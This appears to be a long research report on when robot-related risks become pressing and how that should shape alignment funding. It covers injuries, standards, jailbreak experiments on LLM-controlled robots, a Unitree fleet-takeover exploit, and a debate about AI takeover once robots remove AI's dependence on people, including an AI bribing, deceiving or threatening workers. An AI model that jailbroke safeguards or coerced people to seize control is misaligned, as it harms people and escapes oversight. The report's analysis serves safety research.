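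Delivery robots spend more time among the public than humanoids do. A lawsuit filed in Arizona alleges that one injured a 73-year-old university employee in 2023 (*Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot*, 2026). *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that a cyclist in New Jersey also plans to sue over an alleged collision with a robot. The press reported the Arizona case three years after the alleged injury, so a search of recent press reports will miss some accidents that have already happened.

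### Why humanoids have no reliable injury rate

Nobody can calculate a rate of injuries per hour worked for humanoid robots, because both numbers are unknown. Nobody systematically records the injuries robots cause at shows, in shops or in homes, so the known cases are mostly those that someone filmed. Workplace records don't fill the gap. The US census of workplace deaths removes brand names from its accounts, so a researcher may not be able to tell whether a robot involved in a death was a humanoid.

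Operating hours are just as hard to find. Wang's estimate of about 2,000 humanoids in real-world use doesn't include how long they ran. One of the few published figures is Agility's 65,000 hours with Digit. Even if Digit had injured nobody in that time, the true rate could be as high as one injury every 22,000 hours, by the 3 ÷ n rule used earlier for task failures. That is about one injury for every ten years of full-time work. Digit also spent those hours mainly in protected cells.

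Deaths are rarer, so measuring their rate takes far more hours of robot operation. The hours in the table below are illustrative, based on the assumptions that the United States had an average of 200,000 industrial robots during Layne's period, each working 5,000 hours a year, and that 2,000 humanoids each worked 1,000 hours.

| | Robot-hours | Deaths | Deaths per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
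| US industrial robots, 1992–2017 | 26 billion | 41 | about 1.6 |
| Humanoids in real-world use | 2 million | 0 (assumed) | anywhere from 0 to 1,500 |

On these assumptions, even if humanoids have caused no deaths so far, their death rate could still be almost a thousand times that of industrial robots. They would have to work about 1.9 billion hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier. With each robot working 5,000 hours a year, that would take a fleet of 10,000 humanoids 38 years and a fleet of a million less than five months. Accident statistics will therefore become informative only once robots are widespread, which is too late to help decide whether to start safety research.

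### The energy of a fall

Physics can show how badly a robot could hurt someone before any accident happens. A standing robot has potential energy because of its height, and in a fall this becomes energy of motion:

E = m × g × h

Here m is the robot's mass, g is 9.8 metres per second squared and h is how far its centre of mass drops. A standing humanoid's centre of mass is at roughly half the robot's height.

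Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies the energy of its fall by 16, because it has eight times the mass and falls from twice the height. The energy that the motors must supply also grows 16-fold at the same acceleration, because the heavier limbs move twice as far. Brooks gives this increase as eightfold, which counts only the extra mass, but adds that the true increase could be greater. The strength of a leg depends on its cross-section, which grows only fourfold, so a larger robot may need proportionally thicker and heavier legs.

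Unitree's G1 and Figure's 02 show the effect. The G1 weighs about 35 kg and is 1.32 metres tall. The 02, which BMW tested, weighs about 70 kg and is 1.68 metres tall.

| | Unitree G1 | Figure 02 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 35 kg | 70 kg |
| Drop of the centre of mass | 0.66 m | 0.84 m |
| Energy of a fall to the floor | 226 joules | 576 joules |
| Speed of the head at the floor, if the robot topples stiffly | 6.2 m/s | 7.0 m/s |

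The Figure robot is 27% taller than the G1, but its fall releases about two and a half times as much energy. A G1 enlarged by 27% in every direction would weigh 72 kg and release 2.6 times as much, so the two robots follow the scaling law closely. The last row treats the robot as a rigid rod that pivots at its feet, so its head hits the floor as fast as an object dropped from one and a half times the robot's height.

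A falling humanoid's legs can also swing out forcefully, because its limbs still carry the energy that the motors added to keep it upright. When the robot recovers its balance, its legs push against the ground and remove that energy within a few hundred milliseconds. A reader asked Brooks why the robot couldn't cut its motors once it sensed a fall, and he replied that the limbs would already be moving, "like an axe falling on you". This is why he advises staying 3 metres away. He says he was too close to a Digit when it fell a few years ago and hasn't gone near a walking one since.

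Makers try to reduce the risk of harm by keeping robots away from people and by designing safer robots. In a comment on Brooks's essay, someone writing for Digit's maker said that industry already accepts robots in work areas closed to people. The same person called a 24-month plan for a robot that could leave its work area "a conservative timeline". Brooks was unconvinced, writing that "all future timelines are conservative until they are not."

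The 24 months given in the reply end in about September 2027. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Agility unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people. The company plans general sales of Digit 5 for the end of 2027, which is close to its schedule. But the unveiling provides no accident record, and the new robot hasn't yet spent years working beside warehouse staff.

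Padding also reduces the force of a blow. Figure 03, the successor to the 02, has foam-padded limbs and touch sensors that detect forces as small as three grams, according to Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*. The average force of a blow is its energy divided by the distance over which it stops. If a swinging limb carries 40 joules (an illustrative figure) and stops within 1 centimetre, the average force is 4,000 newtons. Padding that extends the distance to 4 centimetres reduces this to 1,000 newtons. Stopping a falling Figure 02 over the same 4 centimetres would take more than 14,000 newtons, so padding protects much better against a kick than against a falling robot. Making the robot lighter reduces both dangers but limits what it can lift.

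### Safety standards and the gap for walking robots

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which has one part on the robot and another on its installation in a workplace. ISO published new editions of both parts in 2025. A companion document from 2016, ISO/TS 15066, covers robots that share a task or workspace with people. The American standard R15.06 follows ISO 10218 closely. All of them start from a risk assessment, in which the employer or installer lists the hazards and adds guards, sensors or speed limits to control them.

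An emergency stop usually makes a fixed arm safe, because an arm without power stays where it is, but the same stop can make a walking robot fall. ISO members have proposed a new standard, and according to their proposal, no existing standard covers this hazard in factories.

| Standard | Covers | Gap for walking humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Hazards of robots that move around |
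| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that balance actively |
| ISO 13482 | Robots outside industry | Factories and warehouses |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Homes, shops and other places open to the public |

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was an early working draft in June 2025. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, under review by a wider group of experts. It still needs a vote across ISO, final approval and publication. Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. That puts publication in about mid-2028, if the members agree on time. A project to adopt the standard in Europe began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

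Even then, the standard will cover only the robot itself. ISO has yet to develop a second part, which will cover installing robots for particular jobs. The draft applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not have applied to the show in Xinjiang or the shop in Saratov. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator fully controls.

People have even less protection from robots at home in the United States. A litigator argues in the Mondaq article that no coherent American framework governs household humanoids, because regulators wrote the existing rules with vacuum cleaners and robot arms in mind. The litigator adds that a court would struggle to define a robot's "design" if its neural network changes after the sale. One robot may also combine an AI model, chips and motors from different companies, so an injured owner may not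 know whom to sue.

Wang considers the lack of standards a key barrier to using humanoids among people. Standards could therefore make deployment faster as well as safer, because factory owners and insurers would have a recognised test to rely on.

### Experiments on unsafe choices by AI models

A robot can also do harm while it moves smoothly and stays upright. If its owner tells it to put something flammable on a hot stove, a contact-force sensor won't help, because the danger is in the task. Researchers have tested whether the language models that plan a robot's actions detect such dangers.

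In *SafeAgentBench* (2024), Yin, Pang and colleagues gave simulated household robots 450 hazardous tasks and, for comparison, 300 safe ones. Language models turned each request into a series of actions. The most cautious system refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. Changing the language model made little difference.

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether several language models would judge harmful robot tasks acceptable and feasible. Every model approved at least one task that could seriously harm someone. Most approved taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or a cane. A robot could do this slowly and within every force limit, and still leave the person unable to move around the house.

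In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues tested deliberate misuse by writing requests designed to get past language models' safeguards. They tried these requests on a self-driving model, a wheeled robot and a Unitree robot dog. In many of their tests, every attempt succeeded, including on the physical robots.

All three experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. In each case a person asked for the harmful action or described it to the model, so the results are evidence that robots may obey dangerous instructions, but not that they would pursue harmful goals of their own. The first two experiments had no physical robot, so they measured the model's judgement, not the chance of injury. A clumsy robot may fail to carry out a dangerous plan, but this protection will shrink as robots become more capable.

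A single security flaw can affect thousands of robots. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in several Unitree models, including humanoids, that could have let an intruder take control of one robot and reach others nearby. Improving the AI model's judgement would offer little protection if the intruder could bypass the model and command the motors directly.

### Which harms depend on the AI model

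Ordinary machine safety measures work regardless of why a robot moves. A fence protects a worker who stays outside it equally well from a programming error, a broken sensor and a badly trained model. It is therefore useful to distinguish harms that guards, distance and limits on force would prevent from harms that they would not.

| Case | What would prevent or reduce the harm | Does it depend on the AI model? |
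|---|---|---|
| An arm hits a worker during maintenance | Cutting and locking off the power before anyone enters | No |
| A performing robot kicks a spectator | A barrier | No, if it is following a fixed routine |
| A humanoid falls on someone | Distance, lower mass, padding | Partly, if the model causes the loss of balance |
| A delivery robot hits a cyclist | Lower speed, better detection | Partly, because it must recognise people |
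| A robot obeys an order to take away someone's cane | A model that recognises the harm and refuses | Yes |
| A robot pursues an unwanted goal | Better training and testing, and controls outside the model | Yes |

Most of the harm recorded so far belongs in the first row, where better AI would have made little difference. Nobody has traced any of the accidents described here to a goal that an AI model learned in training. Hardly any of the industrial robots in the older records had a model that could have such a goal, so their accident history isn't evidence for or against that risk.

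The middle rows will matter more as robots are used outside work cells. A home robot has to touch people and their belongings to be useful, so its owner can't fence it off. It may also have to tell a child from an adult, which the Mondaq article lists as something such robots may be unable to do reliably.

Better accident reports would help separate these causes. Suresh and colleagues recommend recording the robot's model number, which many reports now omit. For a robot run by an AI model, investigators would also need the software version, the instruction the robot was given and a log showing whether a person was in control. With such a log, they could probably have determined within hours whether the robot in Saratov was reacting to the customer's push, following a program or under an operator's control.

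## When each kind of embodied risk becomes pressing

Humanoids have no measured injury rate yet, but we can estimate roughly when injuries would become common by assuming one. The other three embodied risks depend less on total robot hours, so each needs a separate estimate.

### Injuries by single robots

For injuries that robots cause one at a time, the relation is

expected injuries a year = fleet × hours per robot × injuries per hour

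Only hours within reach of people count. The examples below assume 1,000 such hours a year for each robot, or about 20 a week.

Driverless taxis give one rough guide to the injury rate. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports 707 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies Waymo's cars had about 155 such crashes, or 0.7 per million miles. At an illustrative average speed of 15 miles an hour, that is about 10 per million hours. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so the figure includes some that its cars did not cause.

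Machine-safety standards suggest a lower rate. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists the levels engineers use to grade safety functions such as an emergency stop. At level d, a function fails dangerously between once in 1 million hours and once in 10 million hours. Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Performance* lists an industrial robot's safety modules at this level. The rate of injuries could differ, though, because an emergency stop can fail when nobody is near, and a robot can hurt someone while all its safety functions work.

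The next table uses an assumed rate of 1 injury per million hours, with results for 0.1 and 10 per million in brackets. All three rates are illustrative, and the true rate could be higher than any of them, since Digit's 65,000 logged hours are too few to rule out 40 injuries per million hours.

| Path | Fleet, end of 2030 | Injuries a year | Fleet, end of 2035 | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
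| Low | 0.3 million | 300 (30–3,000) | 1.8 million | 1,800 (180–18,000) |
| Middle | 1 million | 1,000 (100–10,000) | 7.5 million | 7,500 (750–75,000) |
| High | 2.4 million | 2,400 (240–24,000) | 25 million | 25,000 (2,500–250,000) |

Bank of America Institute also gives yearly forecasts, which would put the high path's fleet at 2.9 million in 2030 and 26 million in 2035. That difference is much smaller than the hundredfold range in the injury rate.

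Suppose that exposure begins at 1,000 injuries a year worldwide, an illustrative threshold. The dates are then:

| Injuries per million hours | Fleet that causes 1,000 injuries a year | High path | Middle path | Low path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| 1 | 1 million | 2029 | 2030 | 2034 |
| 0.1 | 10 million | 2033 | 2036 | 2041 |

Dates after 2035 depend on growth continuing at the same pace. Shipments in 2026 are running well below the high path, so the earliest date on that path is more likely to be 2027. A tenfold change in the injury rate moves the date by three to seven years, about as much as the choice of fleet path does. A better estimate of the injury rate would therefore help a funder predict the date as much as a better sales forecast would.

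The injury rate will also change. It will fall as manufacturers fix faults, but it could rise if robots move from warehouses into homes with children. On the low path the fleet grows by 40% a year, so halving the injury rate every two years would keep the yearly number of injuries constant. With the same improvement, injuries would still rise slightly on the middle path and by about 13% a year on the high path.

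### Faults that many robots share

The formula gives an average, and an average hides the danger of a shared fault. The number of people hurt in one such event is roughly

N × s × v × a × p

where N is the fleet, s is the supplier's share of it, v is the share of that supplier's robots with the faulty software, a is the share near a person at the time, and p is the chance that a faulty robot hurts someone before staff stop it. A robot that spends 1,000 hours a year near people is near someone about 11% of the time. The example also assumes that all of the supplier's robots run the same version and that p is 1%, both illustrative.

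| Fleet in 2030 | Largest supplier's share | Robots with the fault | People hurt in one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (middle path) | 43% | 430,000 | about 470 |
| 2.4 million (high path) | 10% | 240,000 | about 260 |

The smaller fleet has the worse accident because one company supplies a larger share of it. A fault like this once every 20 years would add only about 24 injuries a year to the middle path's average of 1,000. But it could injure all 470 people on the same morning, with no earlier accidents as a warning.

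The 43% in the table is AgiBot's share of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The top five makers together had 86%. They still had 85% in the third quarter, IT Home reports, but AgiBot's share had fallen to 28.8%. The chance that two robots picked at random from the same period's shipments came from the same maker fell from about 29% to 20%.

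A supplier's share can overstate the number of robots at risk. AgiBot sells three product lines, and a fault in the software for a dancing robot may not exist in the software for a robot that loads factory machines. The share can also understate the number because competitors may build on the same open AI model or buy the same parts. Morgan Stanley found that nearly every robot developer relies on critical components from China and other parts of Asia. A bad batch of gears would wear out over weeks or months, and owners would notice the first failures, whereas a faulty software update can reach every robot in one night.

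Suppliers can limit the harm from a faulty update by sending each update to a few robots first. With 430,000 robots, a first stage of 1% would expose 4,300. Staged release works for faults that show up quickly. It would probably miss a fault that appears only on a certain date or with a rare object, or an unwanted goal that the model acts on only in unusual circumstances. Alignment research can add the most in those cases, because ordinary product testing is unlikely to find such problems.

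An intruder can deliberately cause a shared failure. The Unitree flaw disclosed in September 2025 could spread between robots without any user action, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Olivier Laflamme found a new way to take over the G1 humanoid and spread the attack to nearby robots, but he tested it on only two robots in one room, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that actual spread depends on how owners configure and patch their robots. A data centre with dozens of robots in one hall is a better target for this kind of attack than scattered robots, which are hard to infect this way.

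Exposure to faults shared across one maker's robots probably comes before exposure to single injuries. If the threshold is 100,000 robots from one maker, and the largest maker has 30% to 43% of the fleet, the three paths reach it between 2027 and about 2030. A shared fault affecting fewer robots is already possible, since AgiBot alone had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026.

### Misuse and military use

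Misuse can start with a single robot, although a larger fleet gives intruders more targets. Laflamme says an intruder could record sound and video through a G1, replace its AI models or switch off its collision detection.

Today's humanoids are clumsy, slow and short of battery life, which limits the harm people can do with them. Anyone planning violence has easier means. Serious misuse will probably become more attractive as humanoids become more capable, possibly years before they are common.

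Armed forces can use even less capable robots. A weapon does not have to fold towels, open doors, last long or be safe near people, and it can move on wheels, tracks or rotors. The first-person-view drones built for the war in Ukraine show that numbers can grow without the breakthroughs that household robots still need. People pilot these drones through a camera, so the number built overstates how many an AI system controls. This risk becomes pressing when software takes over the flying and the choice of targets, and humanoid forecasts do not indicate when that will happen.

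Military use also combines misuse with shared faults. An army cannot test an AI model in every situation the model will meet. If thousands of armed machines run the same model, a flaw that testing missed could affect all of them at once, and whoever controls the software could turn them against the government that bought them. Standards for workplace robots would not help, because they do not cover weapons or owners who intend harm.

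### Robots and AI systems' dependence on people

AI systems cannot yet keep themselves running without people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as a set of AI systems, with the chips, power supply and robots they need, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

The argument that robots would remove a check on such a system has four steps:

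- A system with long-term goals needs to keep running to achieve them.
- To keep running, it needs physical work, from mining quartz to maintaining power lines.
- While only people can do some of that work, the system would defeat its own goals by killing them.
- Robots that can do all of it take away this reason for restraint.

In January 2026 Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and has long reported on delivery robots and self-driving cars, debated this with her in Asterisk. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening. His median estimate is 50 years.

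Cotra and Lee disagree partly about how many robots it would take. Cotra speaks of millions, while Lee thinks of 100 million to a billion. The middle path passes 5 million humanoids in about 2034, but would not reach 100 million until about 2043 even if growth continued at the same rate. Bank of America Institute expects 300 million by 2040. These figures include all humanoids, many of which will greet visitors or record data, so the dates are the earliest at which the number of robots would no longer be an obstacle.

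They disagree more about what happens once AI is clever enough. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, because they are not heavily regulated and stand to profit. *The Autofac Era* predicts that AI will be able to automate almost all physical labour one or two years after almost all mental labour, because robots will take time to make. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the interviewer describes a world in which AI quickly solves robot control and companies rush to build billions of robots.

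Lee replies by pointing to Starship, whose wheeled delivery robots carry lunches at four miles an hour. Six years ago they worked well on a university campus and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held them back. He expects the same problems with humanoids, since a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is not worth buying. He also doubts that AI systems would have the unwritten knowledge that keeps a chip factory running. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could learn the rest from textbooks and trial and error.

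Starship is one company, but its robots worked and then spread slowly. Cotra's forecast requires AI good enough to overcome such delays, which nobody has yet observed. Her dates therefore deserve less confidence than Lee's if robotics progresses at its ordinary pace, but Lee's deserve less if AI begins to do most research.

The check is also likely to weaken gradually. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now do the work that keeps AI systems running. If the number is, say, 30 million, AI systems would still depend on 300,000 people once robots did 99% of the work, and on 3,000 once robots did 99.99%. Cotra worries about the later stage because an AI system could bribe, deceive or threaten a few thousand people much more easily than millions. Lee thinks the number will stay far higher. In his example, a mine in Chile needs someone on site for the 1% of the job its robots cannot do,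 and the economy has many such places.

### Severe harm without robots

An AI system's dependence on people protects them only if the system needs to survive and would otherwise kill them all. It does not protect them from a system that is indifferent to its own survival, or from a person who uses AI to make a weapon. It also does not stop a system from taking power and keeping people at work. Cotra considers it plausible that AI could control the world while people still do key physical tasks, and says that safety measures should not wait until AI is self-sufficient.

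Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems would not need superhuman intelligence to defeat humanity. Systems with roughly human abilities could outnumber people and gain more resources, and would have the advantage if they worked together. In the first stage described in *The Industrial Explosion*, AI directs human workers, which requires only that AI get better at thinking. Lee agrees that a society run by an AI model, with workers taking instructions through earpieces, could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace those workers. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, and doubts that people would put up with it.

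Software can also spread without robots or willing helpers. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus that uses AI models to break into computers and then runs the models on the computers it has infected. The virus still depends on people to power and repair those computers.

The opposing view is that taking and holding power would be much harder without robots. *The Industrial Explosion* says that many routes to an AI takeover require control of new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth would bring the danger sooner. Robots would also let an AI system repair its power supply or guard its data centres without human help. But a system that already controlled governments or companies could order people to build the robots, so the robots might arrive after the takeover.

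On balance, an AI system's dependence on humans is a strong check on it killing everyone but a weak check on it seizing control. Robot forecasts can help to estimate when the first danger might arise, but they should not be used to date the second, which could come through software and persuasion while humanoids are still limited to simple tasks such as carrying boxes. The first danger could also arise without robots. Cotra thinks very capable AI might design tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves, in which case a small robot fleet would be no reassurance.

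### Working back to a start date

The latest year to start safety work is

exposure year − years of research − years to write a standard − years of product design

If research takes three years, a standard another three and product design one, work has to start seven years before exposure. That means starting in 2025 for exposure in 2032, and in 2033 for exposure in 2040. These lengths are assumptions, although three years for a standard matches ISO's timetable for its standard on walking robots. At the end of 2026, any risk with exposure before the end of 2033 is already pressing.

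| Lead time | Exposure in 2030 | 2032 | 2036 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (product change only) | 2029 | 2031 | 2035 | 2039 |
| 4 years (no standard needed) | 2026 | 2028 | 2032 | 2036 |
| 7 years (the case above) | 2023 | 2025 | 2029 | 2033 |
| 14 years (research takes ten years) | 2016 | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 |

The last row uses the short end of Brooks's range for turning a new idea into solid laboratory demonstrations. If alignment methods for robots take that long, work has to start in 2026 even if exposure doesn't come until 2040. Some fixes are much quicker. Unitree closed the part of Laflamme's attack that ran through its own servers within about two months, though the faults inside the robot will take longer. Committees can also start drafting before the research is complete. If drafting and research overlap by two years, the seven-year lead time falls to five.

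Faster AI-assisted research would shorten only part of the lead time. If AI cut the research stage from three years to one, the total would fall from seven years to five. Even instant research would leave four years, because experts must still review and vote on a standard and engineers must still test hardware. AI companies say they plan to redirect AI labour to safety when progress accelerates, but Wilbin, introducing an interview with Cotra, notes that none has committed to a specific share of that labour.

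The same AI could also make capable robots arrive sooner. Suppose it moves exposure from 2036 to 2032 and cuts the lead time from seven years to five. The latest start date for safety work then moves from 2029 to 2027, even though the work goes faster. AI assistance allows a later start only if it shortens the lead time by more than it brings exposure forward.

In the table below, the date ranges for injuries and shared faults depend on the illustrative thresholds above, and the lead times are assumptions.

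| Risk | Trigger | Date range for exposure | Lead time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury by a single robot | About 1 million robots working near people | 2029–2034; 2027–2041 if the injury rate is ten times higher or lower | 1 year for barriers and padding, 7 for methods that need a standard | Moderate that injuries will rise with use, low on the rate |
| Fault shared across a fleet | About 100,000 robots from one maker on the same software | 2027–2030; smaller events possible now | 1 year for staged updates, 7–14 for finding hidden goals | Moderate on the date, low on how often such faults occur |
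| Misuse and military use | A few capable machines, or armed machines that choose their own targets | Misuse possible now; military date unknown | Months for a software patch, unknown for military controls | High that no large fleet is needed, low on the scale of harm |
| End of AI systems' dependence on people | Robots able to do nearly all the work behind chips and power | 2031–2036 on Cotra's view, about 2076 on Lee's median | 7–14 years | Low |

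## How deployment timing should affect alignment funding now

If safety work takes seven years to reach robots on sale, work that starts now will be late for any robots that spread before the end of 2033. This timing alone doesn't determine how much a funder should spend, because money for robot safety would come from budgets that also pay for work on AI systems without bodies.

### What funders spend now

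Grantmakers expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than three times the roughly $570 million they gave in 2025. Both totals are sums of the figures for 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform for small grants. They include some money twice because funders also give to one another, and the 2026 total includes guesses about unannounced grants. Neither includes what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

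More than half of the 2026 money will probably come from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the grantmaker committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Alignment is only part of this work, so its total must be lower. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), supports only alignment. It has £27 million and has announced its first 60 awards.

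Very little of this money goes explicitly to robots. Manifund's profiles of the 13 funders list priorities from cyber-security to digital minds, but none mentions robots. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists 47 projects, and only one, "INSPECT: Inference-time Safety for Physically Embodied Chain-of-Thought in Robotics", refers to robotics in its title. The foundation does not say how much that project received. Schmidt Sciences also co-funded a 2026 call worth up to $10 million in total, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes the subject as AI agents that share digital infrastructure.

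The clearest case of dedicated funding is the seed grant that a non-profit launched with in mid-2026. It came from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants, usually seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000. According to the Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), companies have raised over $18.7 billion to build robot models and humanoids, while dedicated funding for the models' safety "rounds to zero".

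The gap is real, but that comparison exaggerates it. The $18.7 billion was raised over several years and includes money for a company for which robotics is one of several applications. Some researchers also study the safety of robot models without a grant labelled for it. The white paper cites work on interpreting VLAs, jailbreaking robots and teaching them rules of conduct. The institute is asking for donations, so it has a reason to stress how little others give.

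Padding a robot's limbs or standardising its emergency stop is industrial safety engineering, not alignment. Counting that work would make alignment research on robots look well funded.

Nobody can estimate from published figures what share of alignment funding goes to robots. Every $2 million spent on them would be about 0.1% of the 2026 total.

### When early work is worth more

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked when safety work does the most good in reducing risks that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The further away a danger is, the less anyone knows about its form, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. Early research may address the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved anyway. He considers it plausible that specific research done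 now is worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

Other effects favour an early start. Changing direction saves more effort the sooner it happens, new skills last for years, and an hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. Ord adds, with less confidence, that some research requires a long series of steps that extra staff cannot do in parallel. He therefore recommends that people concerned with existential risk first choose a direction and build up skills, people and money, and leave most research on specific risks for later.

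Applied to robots, this favours training researchers over perfecting a safety method for today's models. But Ord was writing about dangers he placed 25 to 35 years away. If robots spread within ten years, researchers recruited now will have to start work almost at once. One reader of the essay also objected that a field attracts good researchers by doing interesting research, not by talking about it. Ord accepts early research for that purpose and for testing whether a risk is credible. In the more recent *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody can say precisely when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should shape the whole portfolio of work.

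An unlikely early date can deserve more money than a likely late one. If the danger comes late, many other people will have time to work on it, but only people working now can prepare for an early one. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares the value of a little extra work on AI that arrives soon (S) and AI that arrives later (L):

value of S ÷ value of L = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

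Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work everyone will have done by the time it arrives. The last fraction is inverted because he assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. One more unit of work therefore adds less when the total is large.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work for the early case was worth about three times as much as extra work for the late case, although his colleagues thought the late case more than four times as likely. When he instead assumed that work done now makes the field grow and so produces more work later, the ratio fell to 0.66, which favours the late case.

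These results are only a rough guide, because five to eight people answered each question and they disagreed widely. Combining the lowest answers in the first model gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives about 150. The estimates were also about AI in general, and for robots the last fraction could be very large. If yearly spending on robot alignment started in 2027 and doubled every year, the total by 2040 would be more than 200 times the total by 2032. But that growth might never happen unless someone starts the field, and in that case Cotton-Barratt's second model applies.

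*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how fast a single funder should spend its savings. The funder can save, pay for research or buy influence over AI developers. Savings earn interest, research goes out of date, and influence becomes more expensive as others compete for it. The chance of a good outcome rises along an S-curve as research and influence accumulate, and a program searches for the spending schedule that maximizes this chance.

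One analysis concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year, when actual spending was at most 3%. The highest rate applied if AGI was likely by about 2030 and making it safe was hard. In the middle case, with a median AGI date of 2040, the rate was about 12%.

The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". He and Corlouer say the model's biggest weakness is its poor treatment of other people's research. Their wealth estimate also happens to illustrate the risk of saving, since more than half of the wealth they counted in the effective altruism movement belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month.

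The model gives a spending rate for AI safety as a whole, not a share for robots, but two of its features matter here. First, doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research, so $10 million a year for ten years yields five times as much as $100 million in a single year, ignoring any research that goes out of date. Second, the model's measure of success rose by 56% if the funder learned a year ahead that AGI was coming and could spend 20% of its money in that year. A funder who keeps some money in reserve therefore needs a reliable way to tell when robots are about to spread.

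### Dividing a budget

Logarithmic returns lead to a simple rule for dividing a budget. Suppose that spending x on an area produces a benefit of w × ln(x), where w is the area's weight. The last dollar spent on that area is then worth w ÷ x. If that value were higher in one area than in another, moving money between them would increase the total benefit, so in the best division it is the same everywhere. Each area's share of the budget is therefore

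its weight ÷ the sum of all weights

The weight is the product of the stakes, the tractability (how much the work can reduce the harm) and the usefulness of doing the work early, which depends on when robots spread. In an illustrative example, today's work has a usefulness of 1 if robots spread around 2030, 0.6 if around 2035 and 0.3 if around 2040.

- A funder who gives the three dates probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40% expects a usefulness of 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.56.
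- A funder who gives them 50%, 30% and 20% expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.74.

Using the earlier dates instead of the later ones raises the weight by about a third. To convert weights into funding, we assume that the stakes and tractability of robot alignment both equal 1 and that the weights of all other areas add up to 50.

| Case | Weight of robot alignment | Share of a $1 billion budget |
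|---|---|---|
| Later dates | 0.56 | $11 million |
| Earlier dates | 0.74 | $15 million |
| Later dates, stakes five times as high | 2.8 | $53 million |
| Earlier dates, stakes one-fifth as high | 0.15 | $3 million |

Two funders would differ by $4 million if they disagreed about dates, but by far more if they disagreed fivefold about the stakes. Disagreements that large are easy to find. For example, someone concerned mainly about injuries and someone who thinks robots would remove an AI system's dependence on people could differ about the stakes by much more than a factor of five.

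Timing matters more if early work loses its usefulness faster. Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. That implies a loss of about 4% to 15% a year over those 28 years. The example's fall from 1 to 0.3 over ten years is within that range, at about 11% a year.

| Usefulness for 2030, 2035 and 2040 | Later dates | Earlier dates | Increase |
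|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.82, 0.66 (4% a year) | 0.79 | 0.88 | 11% |
| 1, 0.6, 0.3 (11% a year) | 0.56 | 0.74 | 32% |
| 1, 0.44, 0.2 (15% a year) | 0.46 | 0.67 | 47% |
| 1, 0.1, 0.01 (37% a year) | 0.24 | 0.53 | 118% |

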